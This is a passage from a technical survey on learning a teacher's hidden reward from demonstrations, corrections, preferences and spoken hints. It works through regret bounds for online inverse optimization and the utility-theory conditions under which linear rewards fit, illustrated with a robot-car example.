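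One method assumes that a person means to correct one feature at a time. For each feature, the robot could work out how its plan would change if that feature's weight changed, then pick the feature whose predicted change best matches the push. This is too slow to do while the robot is moving, so the method also assumes that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then scales all the features to be equally sensitive and updates only the weight of the one that changed most.

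In the car's first correction, closeness to doors changed by −0.6 and deviation by 0.4. The one-feature rule updates only the weight on closeness to doors, which moves the weights to (−1.6, −2). These weights make the car choose the teacher's path, but their ratio is 0.8, further from the true ratio of 3 than the ratio of 1 that the full update reached. The teacher deliberately accepted the extra deviation to avoid the doors, so the one-feature rule discards useful evidence about the trade-off between the two features.

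The one-feature rule helps when the extra changes are accidental. In a simulation, a person wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it toward their own body. They corrected the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made no errors, the two methods behaved identically.

Twelve people then tried both methods on a real robot arm. In one task the cup was only too high, and in the other it was also at the wrong angle. The one-feature rule had its clearest advantage when both features were wrong, where its final weights were closer to the true ones than the full update's. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but left the height further from its target than the full update did. In both tasks the rule made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and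 participants felt that they had less to undo.

But the study found no significant overall difference in the regret of the executed movements, the force people used or the time they spent pushing. Better weights at the end of a task mainly help with the next task, and the study didn't test that.

### Corrections depend on the robot

All of these robots treat each correction as separate evidence, which can mislead them when a person's second push repairs a side effect of the first. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), the robot instead reasons about several corrections together. If someone tilts a cup while lowering it and then straightens it, the robot might infer from the first push alone that tilting is fine, but from both pushes it can infer that the person wants the cup low and upright.

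A lack of correction is harder to interpret. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions the common assumptions that people step in only when the robot is significantly off course and that they can tell accurately when a correction is necessary. In its study, 60 participants supervised a robot that picked up and placed objects, and they were more sensitive to poor behavior from a highly competent robot. People might therefore correct a skilled robot but not a clumsy one for the same latent loss. If so, the slack in the regret bound depends partly on how competent people think the robot is, and a lack of correction is weaker evidence of approval when the robot is clumsy.

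## Can demonstrations, corrections and preferences all reduce the same hidden loss?

Each learner so far takes one main kind of feedback. But a person teaching a car at home may want to pick a path for it once, choose between two paths the next time, and later just say "avoid doors". Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa designed the Corrective Feedback Meta-Algorithm to learn from all of these. They reasoned that the teacher's loss is hidden whatever the feedback, so the learner needs a stream of other losses it can compute. It's a meta-algorithm because the designer has to choose how to turn each kind of feedback into a loss and which online learning algorithm to use to reduce those losses.

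### From feedback to new weights

Each round has four steps:

1. The learner takes the action that scores highest under ŵ, and the teacher gives feedback.
2. The learner turns the feedback into a pseudo-loss, ℓ(a), which gives each action a number that the learner can compute.
3. It replaces the pseudo-loss with a hinge loss, h(ŵ), which is a convex function of the weights.
4. It moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the hinge loss fastest.

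The third step is necessary because the weights affect the pseudo-loss only through the action the learner picks. A small change in the weights usually leaves that choice the same, so the learner has no slope to follow. If ā is the action with a pseudo-loss of zero, a standard hinge loss is

h(ŵ) = maxₐ [ŵᵀφ(s,a) + ℓ(a)] − ŵᵀφ(s,ā).

This is the loss from maximum margin planning, with the pseudo-loss in place of the difference between paths. It is never smaller than the pseudo-loss of the learner's own action, because that action scores at least as high as ā under ŵ. If a′ is the action that gives the maximum, the gradient step is

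ŵ ← ŵ + η (φ(s,ā) − φ(s,a′)),

another feature difference.

The robot car can again choose between the path past the doors (0.8, 0.1), the teacher's path (0.2, 0.5) and the detour (0.1, 0.9). Its weights are (−1, −2), so it drives past the doors. The table shows simple pseudo-losses for three kinds of feedback, and the weights after one step with η = 1.

| Feedback | Past the doors | Teacher's path | Detour | New weights |
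|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher picks a path | 1 | 0 | 1 | (−1.6, −1.6) |
| "The detour is better than what you did" | 1 | not judged | 0 | (−1.7, −1.2) |
| "Avoid doors" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | (−1.7, −1.2) |

For the spoken hint, the pseudo-loss is how much closer a path comes to doors than the detour does. After any one of these steps, the car takes the teacher's path, even though the last two kinds of feedback didn't specify that path.

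However, the hint doesn't specify how much deviation is acceptable. With a step twice as large, the weights become (−2.4, −0.4) and the car takes the detour, which the teacher likes slightly less than the other path. The learner has followed the hint and its pseudo-loss is zero, but its latent loss is 0.1.

### When does a small pseudo-loss mean a small latent loss?

The regret argument needs the pseudo-loss to dominate the latent loss, which means that the learner's action must have a pseudo-loss at least as large as its latent loss. If the teacher's reply is an improvement but not the best action, the argument also needs α-informative feedback. A pseudo-loss at least as large as the improvement then gives

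α × latent loss ≤ pseudo-loss ≤ hinge loss.

Changing the units can help when the pseudo-loss is lower than the latent loss. When the teacher picks a path, the path past the doors has a latent loss of 1.4 and a pseudo-loss of only 1, but dividing the teacher's weights by 4 reduces the latent loss to 0.35. Other failures are harder to fix. A preference between two paths that the car didn't take gives no pseudo-loss for the path it did take. The spoken hint gives the detour a pseudo-loss of zero, which is too low in any units.

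The argument then has to limit the hinge losses. Online gradient descent, started from zero with a suitable step size, guarantees that over T rounds

Σ h(learner's weights) ≤ Σ h(u) + ‖u‖G√T

for any fixed weights u, where G is the greatest length of a gradient. Dividing by αT gives

average latent loss ≤ (1/α) × [average h(u) + ‖u‖G/√T].

The last term shrinks as learning goes on but the other term stays, so the bound is useful only if some fixed weights fit nearly all the feedback. This condition can fail when the feedback is noisy or the features leave out something the teacher cares about.

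To fit the feedback, u must give the path the teacher picks a score at least 1 higher than any other path's, so ranking the paths correctly is not enough. Under the true weights, the chosen path scores only 0.1 higher than the detour, so we have to multiply the weights by ten, to (−30, −10), to reach this margin. ‖u‖ is then about 32, and with both features between 0 and 1, the last term in the brackets takes 200,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. The weights (−4, −3.5) also reach the margin in this round and would need only about 5,700 rounds, but they may not fit the teacher's later choices.

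Schmittle and colleagues conclude that they can obtain the same regret bounds regardless of the feedback. The bounds do shrink at the same rate with T, but α, the length of u and the misfit can all differ between kinds of feedback, so one kind may need far more rounds than another.

### The trouble with coactive learning

Coactive learning doesn't fit this argument easily. Schmittle and colleagues' first reduction of it to their scheme gives a vacuous bound, which is true but doesn't limit the latent loss. They fix this with the proof for the preference perceptron.

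For example, suppose the loss over weights is ŵᵀ(φ(s,a) − φ(s,ā)), where a is the learner's action and ā is the teacher's improvement. A gradient step on this loss is exactly the perceptron's update. But the loss has no margin, so zero weights make it zero, and a small bound on the learner's total loss doesn't limit its latent loss.

The perceptron proof instead measures the teacher's improvements by the true weights and shows that the total improvement grows no faster than √T. It doesn't require a margin, so it avoids the drawback of scaling up the true weights.

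### Three homes and three programmed teachers

Schmittle and colleagues tested the algorithm with the simulated car in three homes. The car chose from 64 candidate paths at each step. Three programmed teachers, each with a different task, corrected it over ten trials apiece. The researchers measured the latent loss. They also varied the noise in the feedback and the threshold at which the teachers stepped in, and concluded that the car learned quickly from a variety of noisy feedback.

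The loss fell toward zero in the task of avoiding doors but settled near 20 in the other two. This is odd, because the teachers corrected every loss above 1.0, and that threshold is in the same unit as the loss. The teachers' tolerance for small losses can explain a loss of up to 1.0 per decision, so it could account for the result only if each plotted value added up the losses from twenty or more decisions.

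If the values are for single decisions, the teachers must have kept correcting the car without improving it. Successive corrections may have cancelled each other out. Mehta, Meng and colleagues describe a similar failure in robots with fixed learning rules. A person who over-corrects a robot arm can make it swing between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it, without settling on what the person wants. Or the best of the 64 paths may have been only slightly better than the others in some feature, so the car needed very precise weights to find it. We can't tell these explanations apart from the loss alone, but we could with a record of the weights and the number of corrections over time.

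The experiments therefore show that the method can work when a program supplies the feedback, but that it doesn't always bring the loss below the level the teacher tolerates.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, had unified the kinds of feedback in another way, by treating any feedback as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function translates each option into robot behavior. For example, a person can switch off a robot or do nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the path it was about to complete. If the person switches it off, the robot can conclude that they probably prefer standing still. For a spoken instruction, the grounding is an equal mixture of all the paths that fit the words.

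The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β × reward of c), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This is the maximum entropy model with a different set of options for each kind of feedback. With a linear reward and a fixed set of options, the negative logarithm of this probability is convex in the weights, so it can serve as the loss in Schmittle and colleagues' third step, and the designer doesn't have to invent a pseudo-loss.

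But the designer does have to know which options the teacher was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit set of options is risky because the robot doesn't observe it and may get it wrong. If the car's teacher has never noticed the detour, choosing another path is no evidence against the detour.

The designer also needs a value for β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) argues for estimating it separately for each kind of feedback, since answering a question about two paths may be much easier than demonstrating one. Suppose the teacher mistakenly prefers a path worth −2.5 to one worth −1.2. Under the true weights, this mistake has a probability of 21 percent if β = 1 but only 0.15 percent if β = 5, so at the higher value a single mistake is strong evidence against the true weights.

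In their simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. They estimated β by asking a person to give feedback according to a known reward, and this improved learning even when the person's mistakes were systematic and didn't follow the model. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when people made many mistakes.

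### How much does each kind of feedback rule out?

As β grows, the noisy choices turn back into inequalities. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that with a linear reward, demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all reduce to

wᵀ(φ(preferred path) − φ(other path)) ≥ 0.

These kinds of feedback differ in how many inequalities they give and which paths they can compare. In a small gridworld with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because one demonstration compares the chosen path with every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the weights most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

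The car example shows why the order can change. When the teacher picks a path, the learner finds that the door weight is between 2/3 and 4 times the deviation weight. Repeating the demonstration adds nothing, because it doesn't show which of the two rejected paths is better. If the teacher says that the detour is better than the path past the doors, the lower limit rises from 2/3 to about 1.14. Larian and colleagues prove that a full set of comparisons leaves strictly fewer possible weights than any other kind of feedback. This can't hold in a task with only two paths, because a comparison and a demonstration then give the same inequality.

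A learner can't find out from feedback how much the teacher dislikes doors if the house has none. Larian and colleagues' algorithm therefore first picks environments that together allow the most distinct inequalities, and then picks feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each kind, and held back ten of each. In the held-back layouts, the learned rewards led to almost no regret, while rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to more.

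The ranking also depended on the task when feedback was chosen at random. On a grid with lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons, because the stops occurred just before the robot entered the lava, while most random pairs of paths had nearly the same contact with it. The teacher in all these tests was a program that knew the true weights and made no mistakes. A person who doesn't know their own weights couldn't use them to select feedback.

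*MAVRL* (2026) compares what a learner infers from different kinds of feedback in another gridworld. Demonstrations left the learner uncertain about large areas that the expert never visited. Stops identified bad areas but gave little guidance on where to go instead. Ratings located the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. Combining the feedback let the learner recover the original reward closely. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) also found that combining kinds of feedback often helps, though not always.

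Simulated feedback can make these benefits look more dependable than they are. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generates corrections by running several trained expert models from the same starting point and keeping the best result, but only if it scores higher than the original behavior. Every correction is therefore guaranteed to be an improvement, which isn't true of corrections from people.

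### Tests with people

Later studies with human teachers used other algorithms, so they test the idea of combining feedback rather than Schmittle and colleagues' method. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a neural network to score a person's input above nearby alternatives. In a simulation with six pieces of feedback in total, combining all three kinds led to significantly lower regret than using any one or two. A linear learner based on Jeon and colleagues' method and given all the relevant features did about as well as the network.

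Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. The arm's final movements had lower regret than those from two rival methods in all three tasks, and than those from a third method in one task. The researchers could calculate regret because they had assigned the tasks. The rival methods differed in their learning algorithms as well as in the feedback they used, so the study with people doesn't show how much of the advantage came from combining feedback.

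Speech and physical corrections are a natural combination, because words can identify which feature a push was meant to change. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined them under a linear reward. A language model reads the person's words, along with the feature difference from the push, and estimates which features the person means, how far each weight should move (μᵢ), and how certain that is. The robot then updates each weight:

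ŵᵢ ← ŵᵢ + (vᵢdᵢ + μᵢ) / (1 + vᵢΛᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the feature difference from the push, vᵢ is the uncertainty about the words, and a larger Λᵢ keeps the new weight closer to the old one. The robot mostly follows μᵢ when the words are clear and vᵢ is small, and mostly follows the push when they are vague and vᵢ is large. If the words don't concern a feature, Λᵢ is large and that feature's weight barely changes.

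For the car, suppose the teacher picks their usual path and says "stay away from the doors", which the language model converts to a shift of −2 in the door weight. With v = 1 and Λ = 1 for that feature, its weight changes by (−0.6 − 2)/2 = −1.3, to −2.3, and the weight on deviation stays near −2. The car now takes the teacher's path. But the update does not use the evidence that the teacher would accept more deviation, and neither did the rule of correcting one feature at a time.

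In a simulated road scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the weights was 0.08 with language and physical corrections together and 0.59 with physical corrections alone. Language alone did about as well as the combination in the simulations. But when 15 non-expert drivers used a steering wheel, the combination had significantly lower error than either kind of feedback alone. The participants often spoke indirectly, with phrases such as "move to the right lane" that didn't correspond to any of the robot's features, and one told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering toward it.

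This is the best evidence here that combining feedback helps with real people, because the physical-only and language-only versions came from the same system. But the study was small, and the participants taught a driving style that the researchers had shown them. Participants found the combined system easier to understand than the physical-only version, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

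### Feedback about something other than a better action

Some newer feedback doesn't compare two actions in the same situation. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a person move objects in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. Because the scene changes, features that no action can change no longer cancel when the features are subtracted. They report that the edits revealed preferences that corrections of the robot alone could not. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections to revise the list of features and demonstrations to set the weights.

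A teacher can also help without indicating any improvement. In *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024), the learner tries to follow an instruction, and the teacher then describes what the learner actually did. If a car is told to go to the kitchen but goes to the bedroom, the teacher replies "go to the bedroom". The hidden reward is the probability that the teacher would describe the car's path with the original instruction.

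Naming a path is easier for the teacher than finding a better one, but it is harder for the learner, which has to try different paths to find out what they are called. Misra and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, regret can grow with the square root of the product of the number of possible responses and the number of rounds. With 64 paths and 10,000 rounds, for every algorithm there is some case in which its regret has at least a 9 percent chance of reaching 100.

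To address this, they assume another linear form, in which the probability of a description is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with unknown weights for each instruction. The learner favors responses that score well or whose scores are still uncertain. Its regret then grows with √T and no longer depends on the number of possible responses.

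## How much loss must a learner suffer before it chooses as well as the teacher?

Under the preference perceptron's bound, the average loss shrinks, but the total can grow without limit. A learner whose average loss after T rounds is 2/√T has lost 200 in total after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million. Researchers have known since 2021 that the total can stay below a limit that depends only on d, the number of features, but the first such limit was exponential in d. In 2026, researchers lowered it to a multiple of d and then to a multiple of √d, the slowest growth possible.

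These results come from online inverse linear optimization, in which each round has three steps:

1. A set of possible actions appears, each with its list of d features.
2. The learner picks one.
3. The learner sees which action the teacher picks from the same set, which is the best one by w∗.

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner to a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician chose. The resident is never told how the physician weighed benefits against side effects, or how much worse the proposal was.

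Regret is the total latent loss after T rounds. To make the bounds comparable, we scale w∗ and every feature list to a length of at most 1, so no single mistake adds more than 2 to the regret. The bounds hold even if an adversary picks each set of actions after seeing everything the learner has done.

### From √T to a fixed limit

Bärmann and colleagues introduced this setting in 2017. They applied gradient descent to the loss ŵᵀ(φ(learner's action) − φ(teacher's action)). This gives the preference perceptron's update with a step size and bounded weights. The method's total regret grows as √T. The analysis bounds the sum of the latent loss and the suboptimality loss, which limits the latent loss.

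That argument would work for almost any feedback, but a teacher's best action carries more information. In 2021, Besbes et al. and Gollapudi et al. used this information to track the region of weights that could still be the true ones. Their learners take a point in the middle of that region as the next estimate, so each mistake rules out a large part of it. Regret then grows only with log T, which doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. But every round can add a boundary to the region, and Sakaue et al. estimate that Gollapudi et al.'s method takes at least d⁵T³ operations per round. With d = 10 features and T = 1,000 rounds, that is 10¹⁴ operations per round.

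Sakaue and colleagues reached the same d log T in 2025 with the online Newton step, a standard algorithm that takes shorter steps in directions where it already has much feedback. Its work per round doesn't grow with T, but it has to move its estimate ŵ back into an allowed region after each step. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) drops this correction. ŵ can then grow long, but this does no harm because multiplying ŵ by a positive number doesn't change which action the learner picks.

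Gollapudi and colleagues also had a limit that didn't depend on T, but it was exponential in d log d. For 10 features, that limit is about 10 billion even with a constant of 1. Dewasurendra (2026) reduced the limit to a multiple of d, using a method whose computation per round is exponential in d. Three papers followed within about two months. Cai and colleagues gave a fast method with the same order of regret. The other two papers were *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) and *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026).

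The table leaves out constant factors. The last column excludes the work of finding the best action for given weights.

| Method | Total regret | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | √T | d |
| Besbes and colleagues, 2021 | d⁴ log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | d log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | d log T | d² plus the correction |
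| Sakaue, March 2026 | d log T | d² |
| Dewasurendra, 2026 | d | T to a power proportional to d |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | d² |
| Sakaue, September 2026 | √d | dT to a power proportional to d |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | d² log T on average |

### Guessing a hidden point

Cai and colleagues first turn the problem into a game about a hidden point, w∗. In each round, the learner names a point, ŵ, and an opponent replies with a unit vector v such that w∗ lies at least as far as ŵ in the direction of v. The learner's loss is how far ŵ falls short of w∗ in that direction, (w∗ − ŵ)ᵀv.

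A learner that can play this game can also learn from a teacher by using the point it names as its weights ŵ and picking the best action under them. Let δ be the teacher's features minus the learner's. The teacher's action is at least as good as the learner's under w∗, so w∗ᵀδ ≥ 0, and the learner's is at least as good under ŵ, so ŵᵀδ ≤ 0. Subtracting gives (w∗ − ŵ)ᵀδ ≥ 0, so δ divided by its length is a legal reply. For the robot car's first mistake, (w∗ − ŵ)ᵀδ is 1.6, the sum of its latent loss and its suboptimality loss. Since δ is never longer than 2, the regret is at most twice the total loss in the game.

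The learner keeps a d × d matrix H, which records how much feedback it has had in each direction and starts as the identity matrix. After each reply, it makes three calculations:

s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v)

H ← H + (τ/s) vvᵀ

ŵ ← ŵ + αH⁻¹v.

If H never changed, the last line would be the perceptron's update with every feature difference scaled to the same length. The second line increases H in the direction of the reply, which shortens later steps in that direction. Suppose the car gets 50 corrections that concern only doors. Cai and colleagues set τ to 1/12 when there are two features. After the 50 corrections, H has grown to about 9.4 in the door direction but is still 1 in the deviation direction. Another correction about doors would then move the weights about a ninth as far as a correction about deviation.

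### Why the losses add up to a finite total

The proof follows the squared distance between the estimate and the true weights,

D² = (w∗ − ŵ)ᵀH(w∗ − ŵ),

in which a gap counts for more in directions the learner has explored. Let r be the loss in one round of the game. Moving ŵ lowers D² by 2αr, apart from an overshoot of at most α²s². Increasing H raises D² by τr²/s, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this to τDr. Cai and colleagues choose τ small enough that τD never exceeds α, so D² falls by at least αr − α²s² in every round. It can't fall below zero, and adding up all the rounds gives

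α Σ r ≤ (initial D²) + α² Σ s².

The remaining step, showing that Σ s² is finite, uses the trace of H^(−1/2), which is the sum, over d perpendicular directions, of one divided by the square root of H's size in that direction. This sum starts at d, never becomes negative, and falls by at least τs²/4 in each round, so Σ s² is at most 4d/τ for any number of rounds. With Cai and colleagues' settings, τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3d), the total loss in the game is at most 6√3d, or about 10.4d. The regret is at most twice that, about 20.8d.

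Dividing by s in the update of H removes the logarithm. When there is one feature, s² shrinks roughly as 1/t² with the division and as 1/t without it. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, while the first T terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to a total that grows like log T.

Cogentic, an AI system for mathematical research, found the main result from a single prompt. Several of the authors built the system on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The authors verified the proof and extended the result. One extension helps when there are many features but the actions vary in only k independent directions. The learner starts with a low guess for k, doubles it when feedback shows it was too low, and has regret of at most 84k.

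### No learner can do better than √d

Sakaue and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the construction used to prove the lower bound. In each of the first d rounds, the learner chooses between two actions that differ in only one feature, which is +1 for one action and −1 for the other. Each round uses a different feature. Every true weight has size 1/√d and a random sign. The learner can't infer the next sign from earlier rounds, so it chooses the wrong action half the time and loses 2/√d each time it does. Its expected loss is therefore 1/√d per round, or √d after d rounds.

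Their paper states the lower bound as proportional to d because it uses a different scale, on which the length of the feature lists can be up to a multiple of √d. Scaling them down to length 1 makes the bound proportional to √d.

Sakaue's September paper was the first to match this. Its learner compares every pair of available actions at several levels of precision, using matrices that it updates after each round, and doesn't estimate the teacher's weights. It then draws an action at random, with probabilities chosen so that no single action beats the random draw according to its current comparisons. Its expected regret is at most 2²¹√d, which has the best possible growth with d, but Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant. With 100 features, the limit is about 21 million, which is more than the learner would lose by making the worst possible mistake 10 million times.

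The method requires too much computation to be practical. If the power in the table were exactly d, then with 10 features and 1,000 rounds, the learner would have to search for a best action 10⁴⁰ times in a single round. Sakaue left open whether a learner could reach √d in polynomial time.

Gupta and colleagues answered yes in October. They started from Cai and colleagues' method, in which every increase to the matrix H is permanent. Each increase raises D², so the increases have to be small, which adds a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues' learner makes much larger increases but cancels each one when ŵ has moved a set distance in its direction. Canceling an increase lowers D², which offsets the part of the earlier rise that grew with the square of the loss.

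Large increases would be harmful if the learner never canceled them. If every reply pointed in the same direction and ŵ started at a distance of 1 from the true weights, the steps would shrink so quickly that ŵ could move at most 3/√d in total. With ten or more features, this is less than 1, so ŵ would never reach the true weights.

The resulting regret is at most 12.75√d. With 100 features, that is about 128, compared with about 2,080 for Cai and colleagues' method and a lower bound of 10. A variant that leaves H unchanged when s is very small, which means the learner has already explored that direction thoroughly, needs about d² log T operations per round on average. The amount of computation is no longer exponential, but it still grows slowly with T, and whether a learner can reach √d without this growth remains open. This proof also came from an AI system, Google's Colosseum, which runs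 on Gemini 4 and produced it from start to finish. The proof checker Lean has verified all the paper's results.

For the robot car, with both features between 0 and 1 and true weights of (−3, −1), the limit is about 40 on the teacher's scale, so the car can make at most 28 mistakes as bad as its first drive past the doors.

Not seeing its loss can raise the learner's worst-case loss by a factor of at most 6.4. Cai and colleagues consider a version of the game in which the learner finds out its loss after every round. It must still lose √d in the worst case, and a simple rule loses no more than that. Gupta and colleagues' learner never sees its loss and loses at most 6.4√d in otherwise the same game, so most of the difficulty comes from having to choose before the teacher does.

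### A finite total doesn't set a date

A limit on total regret also limits the number of large mistakes. With 100 features and a limit of 128, at most 1,280 mistakes can each add 0.1 or more to the regret. The total number of mistakes has no limit, because infinitely many small losses can have a finite sum. There is also no limit on how late a mistake can happen. The car could drive perfectly for a million rounds and then make a serious mistake, if the next round is the first to test a particular trade-off.

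Kitaoka proves that the online Newton step makes a finite number of mistakes when the features are whole numbers within a fixed range and each round has a single best action. Under these conditions, some set of weights scores the teacher's choice above every alternative by at least a fixed margin. This margin limits the mistakes, so the regret no longer grows with T.

### The lower bound for coactive learning

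Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that for any coactive learner there is a case where average regret is of order 1/√T. Total regret is then of order √T, which seems to contradict a fixed limit. The teacher in their proof always returns the best action, so weaker feedback can't explain the difference.

Their hard case is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' limit because it uses a new feature in every round. Each round offers two actions that differ only in a feature the learner has never encountered. The true weight on that feature has size 1/√T and the sign that makes the learner's choice wrong, so the learner loses 2/√T per round and 2√T over T rounds. This takes T features, so d = T and the total loss is 2√d, well within the limit. If d is fixed, the construction runs out of new features after d rounds.

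The perceptron still has the better guarantee early on. On the same scale, with a teacher who always returns the best action, its total loss after T rounds is at most 2√T, which is below 12.75√d for about the first 41 rounds per feature. A recommender with 10,000 features would reach that point after roughly 400,000 rounds, and the two-feature car after 81.

The newer methods can also learn from teachers who only improve on the learner's action, because the proofs by Gupta and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues require only that the teacher's action be at least as good as the learner's under w∗. The limit then applies to the total improvement. If every correction recovers at least a fraction α of the latent loss, the total latent loss is at most 12.75√d/α. For the car with α = 0.5, this guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 after about 800 rounds. The perceptron's bound required 32,000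 rounds for the same guarantee, or 8,000 if we use the largest possible difference between two paths' features instead of the length of each feature list.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

If a teacher picks a do-nothing action in every round, the learner finds out nothing about w∗, and its loss compared with the best actions can grow in proportion to T. Sakaue and colleagues therefore compare the learner with what the teacher actually did. Let Δ be the total amount by which the teacher's actions fell short of the best ones. Their 2025 bound is of order

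d log T + √(Δ d log T).

The square root matters when the teacher keeps making small mistakes. If the teacher loses 0.01 in every round, Δ is 0.01T. A bound proportional to Δ would allow the learner to stay worse than the teacher by a fixed amount per round forever, but with √Δ the average gap shrinks to zero. The learner doesn't know Δ, so Sakaue and colleagues run about log T copies of the online Newton step with different learning rates and combine them. Sakaue's March method has the same kind of guarantee with a single copy.

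In November, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, removed log T from the bound. The new method adapts Gupta and colleagues' idea of canceling old increases and again combines several learners, so it doesn't need to know Δ either. Its regret compared with the teacher's actions is of order

√d + d^(1/4)√Δ.

With 16 features and a teacher who loses 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds, Δ is 100 and the expression is 4 + 20 = 24, ignoring the constant. The learner's total loss relative to the best possible actions would be 124, of which 100 is the teacher's own loss. If the designer knows that the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, as Syed and Schapire assumed, the bound depends on d only through its logarithm.

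Another way to count errors is to include only those where the teacher's action is worse than the learner's. The distracted teacher, for example, drove past the doors when a better path was available. If the car also proposed driving past the doors, the feature difference is zero and its weights stay the same. But if it proposed the better path, the correction pushes its weights in the wrong direction. Let C be the sum of these errors, each divided by the distance between the two actions' features.

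Cai and colleagues' method then has regret of order d + C, but the designer has to know an upper limit on C to set the step sizes. Its steps shrink so fast that ŵ can move only a limited distance in total, so a run of bad corrections could push it too far away to return. Gupta and colleagues' method needs no such limit and has regret of order √d + C. Neither method permanently rules out any weights, so later correct choices can make up for a mistake. A learner that treats every inequality as true can permanently exclude the true weights after one wrong choice.

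In some problems the learner can detect that the teacher has made a mistake. Suppose the teacher always picks three items out of ten. A correct choice shows that every item picked has a higher weight than every item left out. If one round puts item A above item B and another puts B above A, at least one choice was wrong. For a wider class of problems, called M-convex, Oki and Sakaue restart the learner whenever such a contradiction appears. The regret is then of order (k + 1)d log d, where k is the number of rounds with a mistake, whether trivial or serious. The learner doesn't need to know k.

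### All of these limits assume a linear reward

Every bound in this section assumes that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of the features the learner has. Sakaue's March paper relaxes this assumption in two ways. The weights can depend on known circumstances, so a driver may care more about turns in rush hour. With 22 route features and six conditions, the learner would have to learn 132 weights. Or the learner can use a kernel, a shortcut for working with very long or infinite feature lists, although the computation in round t then grows as t². In both cases, the reward is still linear in a longer feature list that the designer fixed in advance.

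If the teacher also cares about something outside that list, there may be no weights that explain all the teacher's choices. The teacher will then seem to keep making mistakes even under the best-fitting weights, and Δ can grow as long as learning continues. The November bound still holds, but it limits the loss measured with the fitted weights, which can differ from the loss by the teacher's own standards.

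## When can a weighted sum of features express what the teacher wants?

Economists and decision analysts worked out what a sum assumes about people long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. They describe each outcome by its attributes, such as price or noise, and ask when its value is a sum with one term per attribute:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Each term in the sum can be any function of its own attribute. The sum is a linear reward if the designer uses these functions as features, but with the raw attributes as features, it is linear only when every term is a straight line. A linear reward can therefore fail because attributes interact, or because the features don't capture the shape of a single attribute's effect.

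### Trade-offs between sure outcomes

Suppose the robot car's paths differ in noise as well as in closeness to doors and deviation from the route. When both paths are silent, the teacher prefers the path at (0.2, 0.5) to the one at (0.8, 0.1). If this preference, and every other preference between equally loud paths, stays the same whatever their shared noise level, then closeness to doors and deviation are preferentially independent of noise. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, defines the condition this way and notes that the trade-off between two attributes then stays the same at every level of the others.

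The condition fails if the teacher lets a silent car pass close to the doors but not a loud one, because it would wake people up. Each car is equally noisy on both paths, so the noise term in a sum would cancel when the paths are compared, yet the noise changes which path is better. No sum of separate terms for doors, deviation and noise can represent this teacher's preferences. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) gives a simpler example, in which extra left shoes are worth more to someone who has more right shoes.

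Debreu proved in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) that if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, then some sum ranks all sure outcomes correctly, provided that at least three attributes matter and preferences are continuous.

With only two attributes, independence is much weaker, because it holds for anyone who always wants less of both, however their trade-offs vary. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, therefore add the Thomsen condition, which requires certain pairs of indifferences to imply a third. For example, suppose the car's teacher is indifferent between (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.2), and also between (0.3, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.5). If the value of each option is a sum of one term per attribute, each indifference gives an equation. Adding the two equations and canceling the shared terms shows that the teacher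 must also be indifferent between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.2). With weights of (−3, −1), both of these options are worth −1.4.

### Gambles need a stronger condition

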